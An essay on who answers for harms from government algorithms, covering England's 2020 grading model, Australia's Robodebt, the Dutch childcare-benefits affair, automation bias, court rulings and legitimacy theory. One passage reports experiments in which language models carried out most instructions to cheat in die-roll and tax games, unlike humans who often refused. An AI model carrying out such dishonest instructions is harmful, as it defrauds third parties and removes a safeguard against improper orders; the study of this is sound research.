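Blaming one person doesn't leave less blame for the others. Nozick wrote that responsibility is not "a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out".

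On this approach, Williamson is responsible for the instruction. Jon Coles, a former senior official in his department, had warned him in July of doubts about the model's accuracy. But Williamson also had a reason for the instruction, because a sudden jump in grades would be unfair to pupils who had taken exams the year before. Ofqual's leaders can't say that the minister left them no choice, because the law required them to take his instruction into account, but not to carry it out whatever the consequences. They also made outside criticism harder. The Royal Statistical Society offered two experts in April, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society thought too restrictive.

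Thompson's method is useful even when no single act stands out. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI–human teams* (2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose lending team has been rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. The loan officer says she followed the workflow, the supplier says its model only made recommendations, and the compliance unit can't find one decisive action. The bank doesn't need to find such an action if it asks who contributed and what each of them should have known. The supplier may have failed to test its model on that group, and the loan officer may have noticed the pattern and kept quiet.

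The method works less well when every contribution is small and reasonable in itself. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) therefore focuses more on the people who design an organisation, who can be responsible for leaving nobody in charge of catching its mistakes. In England, this would mean asking who had the job of checking for results that no teacher would believe, and who decided what that person could do about them.

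Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, identified four barriers to accountability when computers are involved. One is the problem of many hands. Another is the habit of treating software faults, or "bugs", as a natural hazard for which nobody is to blame. People also make the computer a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Finally, software companies keep the rights to their products while refusing liability for harm the products cause.

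In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) argue that machine learning has made all this worse. Developers often build on models that other companies have trained, so more people help to make each system. It has also become easier to call errors inevitable. If a supplier promises that a system for detecting skin cancer will be 94% accurate, and it is, the supplier can say that it expected the other 6%. But somebody accepted that error rate, just as the welfare minister in the earlier example accepted a known rate of wrongful refusals.

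### Officials who hide behind a system

The people with the most control often escape blame. Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August 2020. The next day the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. The government also announced that day that Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department, would leave because Johnson wanted new official leadership there. Ofqual's chair left at the end of the year. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, stayed in office for thirteen more months and later received a knighthood.

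Who left their job is a poor measure of who deserved blame, since Collier did run the organisation that built the model. But the word "mutant" suggests a result nobody intended, when the model had largely done what Williamson asked for by keeping grades close to those of earlier years.

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, sets out when this kind of evasion counts as agency laundering. Someone responsible for a matter hands part of it to a technology or another process. She then presents the process as having some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability, in a way that hides her own part. As a result, people entitled to an explanation from her don't get one.

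Johnson's remark was at most a failed attempt to shift blame, because the minister's instruction was already public and critics quoted it. Houston's school district came closer to succeeding. It used a private company's secret software to score teachers and treated low scores as grounds for dismissal. In 2017 a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The district could call the scores objective, and teachers who wanted to dispute them lacked the information to do so.

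Politicians can use a system without shifting blame onto it. A minister who delegates a calculation still takes responsibility by saying, "I told them to hold grades steady, and here is why."

### Blame for the nearest person

Blame can also move downwards. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of a system she had little control over. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant received much of the early blame for the 1979 accident, which they misread partly because a light indicated that a valve had closed when it was stuck open.

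Operators who are blamed for the failures of a system they only partly control may still share the fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving, and had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

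Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a black man after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who said that facial recognition hadn't failed and that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief had given his officers a tool that, by his own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

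### Whether machines make bad behaviour easier

The prospect of avoiding blame might also change what people ask a system to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people watched ten die rolls that only they could see and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had a machine do it:

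| How people gave their instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results. The researchers suggest that people cheat more when they can get the machine to do it without stating the lie explicitly.

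The dial is in effect a weight on profit, so this complicates the idea that officials face up to their values when they have to put numbers on them. A minister who raises a weight from 0.3 to 0.4 may find the consequences as easy to ignore as the people with the dial did. Showing her which families would lose their benefits might make them harder to ignore.

When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they requested about as much cheating from a human agent as from a machine. In a tax game, they told machines to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they told human agents to declare.

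Human agents carried out between about a quarter and two-fifths of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have all since been replaced, so the rates may be different now. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on the specific form of cheating to each user's instructions. For a government, the human refusals are probably the more important finding, because replacing clerks with programs removes the safeguard of clerks who won't carry out improper orders.

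These people were cheating for a few cents, while an official who misuses a system usually gains something less direct, such as less trouble in parliament. Other experiments have also had mixed results. In *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019), Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel had people divide money jointly with either a person or a computer, and found no significant difference in how selfishly they chose or how guilty they felt. In *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* (2019), Celso de Melo and colleagues found that people programmed self-driving cars to cooperate more than they themselves did when driving, apparently because they thought less about immediate rewards. Whether people behave worse when they delegate seems to depend on how they give their instructions and what giving them makes them think about.

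### Whether citizens accept the excuse

Evidence is mixed on whether politicians can avoid blame by relying on an algorithm, but some studies suggest that involving a machine helps. In the laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), people who delegated a task that could harm others escaped punishment more easily if they gave it to a machine than if they gave it to a person. In a study of 1,098 Chinese citizens, participants also blamed the authorities less for administrative errors if artificial intelligence had made the error or assisted with it.

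In an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, respondents did not hold public bodies to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated than when an official did. Two experiments with representative American samples asked about judges who had received advice from an algorithm. Respondents did not blame these judges significantly more or less than judges advised by other sources, whether the judges followed the advice or rejected it. They did blame judges more if they thought the judges were abdicating their responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm.

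These studies covered different countries and kinds of harm, and measured blame differently, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Officials should still not count on an algorithm to protect them from blame.

Officials may still expect a recommendation to protect them from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Alex Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions up to 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright argues that judges feared the consequences of a mistake less if they could point to the recommendation. The figures don't prove this, because judges might also take a recommendation as a sign of what the court system wants. Research on managers suggests that human advisers may offer even more protection, since they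 can take some of the blame. The managers preferred sharing responsibility with a human adviser to sharing it with an algorithm, unless they saw the algorithm as socially competent.

### Deference and the human signature

The last person to see a recommendation protects others only if she is willing to reject a bad one. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

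People don't always defer to advice, and they often wrongly reject it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets at the West Point military academy in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line officials and found that most combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement, while some ignored it and few simply deferred to it. But officials may not notice, or may not admit, how much a score influences them.

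In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested their suspicion that people follow advice mainly when it matches their stereotypes, which they call *selective adherence*. Dutch participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that other evidence contradicted. In the first study, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, with 904, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

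A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If so, the improvement may not last. The civil servants may also have known what the researchers were looking for.

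Selective adherence makes responsibility harder to assign. If an official accepts a score because it confirms her prejudice, she can say that she followed the system, and its designers can say that she was free to reject it. Both may be responsible under Thompson's test.

Expecting to have to explain a decision does seem to help. *Computer Says No (2021)* notes that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and use more information, which makes automation bias less of a problem. This is the best argument for giving front-line staff some responsibility, but it holds only if they have time to check a case and the power to change the result.

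Green thinks governments rely far too much on such staff. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines that call for people to oversee public algorithms, and argues that most research shows people can't do this reliably. His conclusion is probably too sweeping, since the child-protection workers in Allegheny County and Colorado did better than it suggests. But even if people can oversee algorithms well, he argues, requiring a human to sign off on each decision makes politicians feel safe adopting a system they would otherwise have rejected, and its flaws attract less scrutiny.

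Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court doubted the accuracy and fairness of a risk score called COMPAS, but let judges consider it in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then the court's doubts about it matter again. Even if a score could reassure a judge without affecting the sentence, that would be a weak reason to use a tool whose accuracy is in doubt.

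Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should get. According to Green, the agency praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics raise its limitations, it describes the result as only a "second opinion" for a caseworker to review. Human review thus lets the agency take credit if the system works and blame the caseworker for missing the mistake if a job seeker wrongly loses a training place.

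## How officials are called to account afterwards

Austria's employment service can call its algorithm precise at one time and a second opinion at another, until somebody with authority makes it justify a particular decision. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, sets out what such a demand involves. Bovens, who was writing about the European Union, calls whoever must explain the decision the *actor* and the body that questions and judges the actor the *forum*. A calculation affects every part of this relationship, sometimes for the better.

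### What a calculation leaves for the forum

The forum needs someone to question. Bovens describes four ways to choose when many people contributed to a decision. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top and let her deal with her own staff, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by his or her own contribution. The last method is the fairest and takes the most work. A calculation can reduce that work, because a well-kept file shows who set each weight and when. But Bovens notes that officials often leave before anyone discovers that their ideas don't work, and a program keeps applying an analyst's choices after she has left. If a supplier wrote the program, its author may never have been a public servant.

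The actor then has to explain and justify what she did. A minister who used a calculation leaves behind a formula, data and a list of rejected options, whereas one who decided by instinct can make up her reasons later. An investigator can change a weight in the formula, run the program again and see whether the recommendation changes. With a learned model, the record may not show why one person scored higher than another. Even a complete record explains a decision better than it justifies it. A Boston parent who hears that 7:15 "had the best score" learns how the district chose that time, but is given no reason to accept the weights.

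Bovens counts at least five kinds of forum: political ones such as parliament and the voters, courts, auditors and ombudsmen, professional bodies, and interest groups or the wider public. Each applies its own standards, so an official can satisfy the auditors and still lose in court. A calculation helps auditors most, because they can check every case at once. A court usually hears one claimant at a time, so a faulty rule that affects 100,000 people may look like a single wrong bill. Publishing the code doesn't solve this. Bovens argues that transparency is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine what an agency publishes.

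A stated aim gives the forum something to measure the official's decision against. The forum can also look up the probabilities the official was working with, which helps it distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. But it may measure only what the objective function contained. For example, an auditor who judged Boston's timetable by the district's four aims would have rated it highly.

Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition of accountability because, without them, giving an account is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as having to answer questions in front of television cameras. Errors are easier to correct when officials follow a calculation, since an agency can trace everyone a faulty rule affected and correct all their cases together. Making a particular person face consequences is harder, because the actor is hard to identify. Johnson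 (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, argues that accountability also depends on shared norms about what actors owe their forums, and she doesn't think such norms exist yet for algorithms.

### Robodebt

Few governments have had to answer for a calculation at such length as Australia's has for the Robodebt scheme. The scheme was an automated rule for estimating people's past income, which the Department of Human Services used to find and recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It was not an optimiser, since it compared no options and had no objective function. The department's successor, Services Australia, says the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019.

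Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax records the department used often gave only a total for the year. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch with the income she had declared, the computer spread her employer's total evenly:

$$\text{assumed income per fortnight} = \frac{\text{earnings reported by the employer}}{\text{number of fortnights in the period}}$$

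Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Over 26 fortnights that averages A$500, so the computer counts A$500 as her income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), it calculates that the department overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 altogether, although she owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty.

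The overview of the royal commission's findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compares Robodebt with earlier practice. Staff used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and ask employers for details. They used income averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt's planners wanted to cover 866,857 cases with as little staff time as possible. Recipients now had to disprove the computer's figure, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance section's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. The computer's figure took effect unless the recipient objected, and many people didn't know there was anything to dispute.

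In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Policy staff added that it could produce wrong debts. In February 2015 two ministers received a memo stating that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed it and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said that no legislation was required. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

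Two forums examined the scheme in 2017. Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, correctly ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but his rulings could help only the people in those cases. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and few other recipients could learn of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could have affected the whole scheme but concluded in April that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) finds that a senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

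The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's own senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. In November the Federal Court declared one of the debts invalid, with the government's agreement. According to The New Daily (2023), the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. The government also decided to reduce to zero every debt based on averaging, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). In September 2025 a later government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

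That later government had also set up a royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She found that the scheme was inaccurate and unlawful, and that officials had acted dishonestly to hide its lack of a legal basis. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that she criticised several ministers, including Morrison for not asking obvious questions and Michael Keenan for not making sure the scheme was legal. She identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from the scheme.

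The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) makes 57 recommendations. It recommends that departments that automate decisions give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language on their websites, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommends that the government consider creating a body to audit such systems. An auditor could have tested the averaging rule on people whose fortnightly pay was known, and would have found its errors without waiting for complaints.

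By 2026, these forums had passed judgement:

| Forum | Year | Judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | 2017 | Averaging alone can't prove a debt | Relief for the people who had appealed |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | 2017 | The scheme complies with the law | The scheme continued |
| Federal Court | 2019 | A debt based on averaging is invalid | Refunds, cancelled debts and a settlement |
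| Royal commission | 2023 | The scheme was unlawful and officials hid this | Reforms, and referrals of individuals to other bodies |
| Public Service Commission | 2024 | Twelve officials broke the code of conduct 97 times | Penalties only for those still in the public service |
| National Anti-Corruption Commission | 2026 | Two officials acted corruptly, and four other people did not | No prosecutions |

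The government paid large sums, but few individuals faced formal consequences. Holmes had recommended that the law allow disciplinary findings against former agency heads, because people who had left were hard to discipline.

The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes referred to it. It reopened the matter after its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest. It eventually made findings of corruption against Wilson and Mark Withnell, who had misled another department about averaging while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Both had retired. The commission did not refer them to prosecutors because their key admissions to it could not be used in a criminal trial and the admissible evidence was too weak. A forum that can compel people to answer may get a fuller explanation but make punishment less likely.

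The commission also heard its witnesses in private to protect any future prosecutions and the reputations of people against whom nobody had yet proved anything. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that New South Wales has convicted several politicians who had first testified in public to its own anti-corruption body. Private hearings also have a drawback when the forum clears someone, since the public can read its reasons but can't watch the witness being tested. The drawback was considerable here because the scheme's officials had concealed its legal problems.

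### Owing an account without being at fault

Holmes noted that Morrison had signed a memo saying the law must change, then took a proposal to Cabinet saying no change was needed, and she thought he should have asked why. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed, saying he could rely on his department's assurance. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and the Cabinet committee was meeting for four to six hours at a time. If he had asked, his officials would probably have told him that they now understood the scheme better and considered it lawful.

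The commission was looking for dishonesty and had good reason to clear him of it. Its argument about the question he didn't ask is weaker. He would have received a reassuring answer, so asking might not have stopped the scheme, but he could still have had a duty to ask. An official who had to put the reassurance in writing might also have thought harder about it.

The commission still accepted that Morrison was answerable to Cabinet for his department's failures. It cited the Westminster convention of ministerial responsibility, under which parliament must always have a minister it can question about what the government has done, even if that minister did nothing wrong.

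*Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2025) helps explain why this isn't a contradiction. It distinguishes everyday praise and blame from accountability frameworks, in which an institution uses rules to encourage some conduct and penalise other conduct. It argues that organisations can have good moral reasons to set up these frameworks because they bring benefits that ordinary praise and blame can't. For example, a rule that the minister must explain whatever her department does gives victims someone to question on the first day, before anyone knows who was at fault. It also gives her a reason to look for mistakes by people she has never met.

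The consequences must still be fair to a blameless person. Bovens warns that holding the top person answerable for everything often leads to penalties out of proportion to what she did. Like the welfare minister in the earlier example, a minister who is not at fault can owe an explanation and repayment but doesn't deserve punishment. She may still have to leave office, since nobody has a right to be a minister and the public may need new leadership to trust the department again.

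Mark Rutte's whole cabinet, including ministers who had never dealt with childcare benefits, resigned on 15 January 2021 over the Dutch childcare-benefits affair. For years, the tax authority had treated small mistakes in claims as grounds for demanding back everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. It chose which claims to check partly with a machine-learning risk model that used nationality as a factor. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts.

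The Dutch cabinet resigned only two months before an election, which Rutte's party won, and he became prime minister again. So although no Australian minister resigned over Robodebt, the Dutch outcome may not be a much stronger form of accountability. Resigning is also quick, whereas identifying and compensating the families took years. Criminal law offered little further accountability because, as Bovens notes, the Netherlands does not accept that organs of the state can be criminally liable.

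### Where a court finds the decision

Before a court can review a government decision, it has to establish that one was made. In 2014 an Australian tax officer entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter telling a taxpayer named Pintarich that the tax office would accept about A$839,000 to settle his account, including interest. He paid, but the office later told him that he still owed interest and that nobody had decided to waive it.

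In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to think about the question, reach a conclusion and express it. The officer had never considered whether to waive the interest, so the letter was not a decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision has to adapt to changes in technology and that an authority should not be able to disown what it has sent out as its decision.

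Kerr has the better argument where citizens cannot know whether a person thought about their case. On the majority's view, the more completely an agency automates its work, the less there may be for a court to review. Parliament can prevent this by law, as Australia's social security legislation does by treating a decision by an authorised computer program as the decision of the department's head.

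Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, solved the problem without such a law. A program had assigned teachers to schools across the country, and some ended up far from home despite their stated preferences. In April 2019 the court said that authorities may automate routine decisions, but that the rule inside the software is an administrative act. The authority must therefore settle its choices in advance, and judges must be able to examine the rule fully. In a second ruling that December, the court held that the decision belongs to the body with the legal power to make it, which must be able to check the program's logic and results. It also refused to let suppliers withhold the program's workings as a trade secret, because they had chosen to sell to a public authority.

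Accountability is harder when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score had been worked out, SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the details secret and said that the bank had made the decision. But the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, so she risked getting an explanation from neither. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

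The ruling makes it harder for an agency to defend its score as only a second opinion. Later that month, Austria's highest administrative court applied it to the employment service's algorithm and sent the case back to a lower court to establish how far caseworkers' decisions depend on the score. A decision signed by a caseworker may still depend on the score if she nearly always follows it.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret,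 it must show the information to a regulator or court, which will weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

Both cases concerned private companies, but the law they interpret also binds public bodies. The kind of explanation the court suggested suits a system that scores people one at a time, because a claimant can dispute a statement such as "You would have received the benefit if you had not moved house this year." An optimiser's answer for one person, however, can depend on everyone else's data. For example, the Henderson School might have kept its 8:30 start if a school across the city had needed fewer buses, but Henderson parents could neither change the other school's needs nor easily check them.

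### The law on oversight and explanation in 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A national law can allow exceptions but must include safeguards. People who face an automated decision because of a contract or their own consent can give their side of the case, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

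The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that help decide on welfare benefits or asylum. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with enough training, competence and authority. People affected by certain decisions made with these systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

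These oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. Systems for uses such as welfare and asylum now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI that forms part of regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The original Act also gave many systems already in public use until August 2030.

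The AI Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt. The data protection rules would have, because the scheme automatically demanded money from individuals. The AI Act might not have covered Boston's timetable either, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on what counts as AI leave out some traditional optimisation methods. The data protection rules might not have applied to the timetable because it set hours for schools without making a separate decision about each child.

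Since 5 February 2026, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given organisations more freedom to make significant decisions about people automatically, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as medical records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. The reach of these safeguards will depend largely on how courts and regulators treat overseers who habitually defer to the system. If a few seconds of a caseworker's attention count as meaningful, an agency can avoid the safeguards by having someone approve each result with little scrutiny.

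### Canada's register and its visa system

Canada has relied more on publication. A 2019 federal directive requires agencies to assess the likely effects of automated decision systems, and in November 2025 the government released a register of AI systems across the federal administration. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries describe each tool, including what it can do, who developed it and what data it uses, but they tend to omit how much discretion staff have, what training they receive and how they deal with uncertain results.

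The researchers conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied the entries and not the offices that use the systems, so some of the missing safeguards may exist. But a member of parliament could not learn from the register who can overrule a system. The register would be more useful to a forum if each entry named the person who answers for the system and explained how to challenge its results.

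People outside a country may have even less chance of getting an explanation from its government. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) studied a Canadian system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. They compared the official impact assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment consists largely of yes-or-no questions and ratings. The combined answers give one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards an agency must provide.

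The researchers found three mismatches between the assessment and the applicants' experience. The government described the process as transparent, but applicants compared one another's results to guess how it worked. The assessment presented a uniform procedure, but applicants' experiences depended on their position in the international system of travel and migration. It also did not capture the effects of waiting, which can disrupt someone's work or keep a family apart.

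Reddit users may not be typical applicants, and their posts can't show whether the sorting system, an officer or a backlog caused a particular delay. The immigration department says only officers refuse applications. But an applicant who waits for months without a decision has no refusal to challenge, and one who lives abroad usually has no vote in Canada and no member of parliament to ask on her behalf.

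## Whether citizens are owed a human decision-maker

Some people would object if Canada's visa system decided applications by itself, even if it made no mistakes and every applicant could get an explanation and a remedy.

One objection to machine decisions is that, in a democracy, the people who judge others should be liable to face judgement themselves, as the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). A program can't meet this condition because, unlike a juror, it can never be a defendant. The argument suits juries better than visa offices, whose officers will never need a visa for their own country. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that people have a general right to a human decision and thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve them better. Most other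 objections to machine decisions concern the public's power over its government.

### Handing on the power to make law

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that a legislature can't pass its lawmaking power on to others, because the people granted it the power "only to make laws, and not to make legislators". Similarly, parents who leave their children with a friend have not agreed to let the friend leave them with a stranger.

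Locke's argument allows a parliament to use a calculation. If a law raises pensions each year in line with prices, parliament has made the rule and statisticians supply the number. But if parliament told a system to maximise welfare and gave legal force to whatever rules it produced, the system or its builders would be deciding what counts as welfare and how much a death matters.

American courts enforce a weak version of this principle. Congress may let an agency make rules if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for failing this test only in 1935. In June 2025 the court voted six to three to reject a challenge to a telecommunications subsidy fund. A private company helps calculate how much carriers must pay into the fund, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision.

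In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr conclude that agencies can use machine learning within these limits. Somebody must state an algorithm's objective function precisely before it can run, which gives it clearer instructions than many statutes give agencies. Courts distrust delegation to private parties because those parties have their own interests, which an algorithm lacks. Courts also ask how likely a procedure is to produce wrong decisions, and an agency can measure an algorithm's error rate. Coglianese and Lehr assume throughout that people will keep choosing the objectives.

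They make a good case about American law, but a precise objective function meets Locke's standard only if the legislature, or someone under its control, chose what went into it. If an agency analyst picked the weights, Congress didn't give the instructions, however precise they are.

### Rule by nobody

Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" in *The Human Condition* (1958). In *On Violence* (1970) she described it as the most tyrannical form of rule, because there is no one left to answer for what happens. Making a minister answerable for the system would meet that objection, but citizens could still be excluded from politics, which Arendt valued as an activity in which people meet as equals, argue, and start things that nobody could have predicted. If an optimiser ran a country perfectly, its citizens would be well looked after but would have no part in public life. On her view,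 better results could not make up for this, because taking part in politics is valuable for its own sake.

In 2016, Danaher raised a related worry about *algocracy*, government in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do. He built on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund replies to an expert who claims the right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Danaher thought the same reply works against an algorithm, if a procedure is legitimate only when the people it affects can understand it and take part. He considered resisting such systems and helping people keep up with them, but doubted that either would work without giving up other things we value.

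Henrik Skaug Sætra defends the opposite view in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He imagines an AI system that forms policy better than people do. Politics seems a natural use for it, since the problems are complex and the consequences can last for decades. He examines objections about participation, legitimacy, transparency, accountability and the fact that machines are not moral beings. He argues that none of them defeats the proposal if people still set society's direction and basic goals, with controls and a backup in place. He thinks such a system might even give citizens better ways to participate.

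Sætra's division between goals and means is hard to maintain. Boston's residents endorsed the district's goals but rejected the timetable, so citizens who set the goals would also need to see the options and be able to change their minds, perhaps several times. But Arendt's argument can't show that any particular decision must stay with people. Few Dutch citizens want to calculate the height of a dike, and they can have a full political life without doing so. Her argument becomes serious when a government delegates so much that citizens have little left to argue about.

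### Reasons and authorisation

Someone who doesn't mind a machine deciding may still insist on a justification. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank whose automated system refuses a customer a loan. The bank explains how the system works, but the customer doubts the statistical method. The explanation is a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the customer's always do, anyone can veto even the best system.

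Binns bases his answer on *public reason*, the idea that rules binding everybody need a justification that all reasonable people could accept despite their different beliefs. Estlund gives the example of a pope who knows God's will directly but still could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. Binns applies this requirement both to the values in a system and to its standards of evidence. A program that had learned from landlords' past choices to reject tenants of a certain religion would fail this test. A tenant's complaint that his religion no longer gives him an advantage would fail it too. If an agency can say only that a neural network produced the result, we may decide that its justification fails by default. But Binns thinks that knowing what a system is meant to achieve can matter more than knowing how it reached a result.

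Many human decisions would fail this test and some automated ones would pass, so the test doesn't show that citizens are owed a human decision-maker. It also leaves some choices open, such as the exact price to put on avoiding a death in the earlier road example, and doesn't settle who has the right to make them.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues that power must normally serve good ends, follow proper procedures and be in the right hands, which usually means that the community has authorised whoever holds it. Even if a dictator is wise and kind, the fact that she is a dictator gives her subjects a good reason to overthrow her. Lazar reserves the word "legitimacy" for the procedures and calls the right to exercise power "proper authority".

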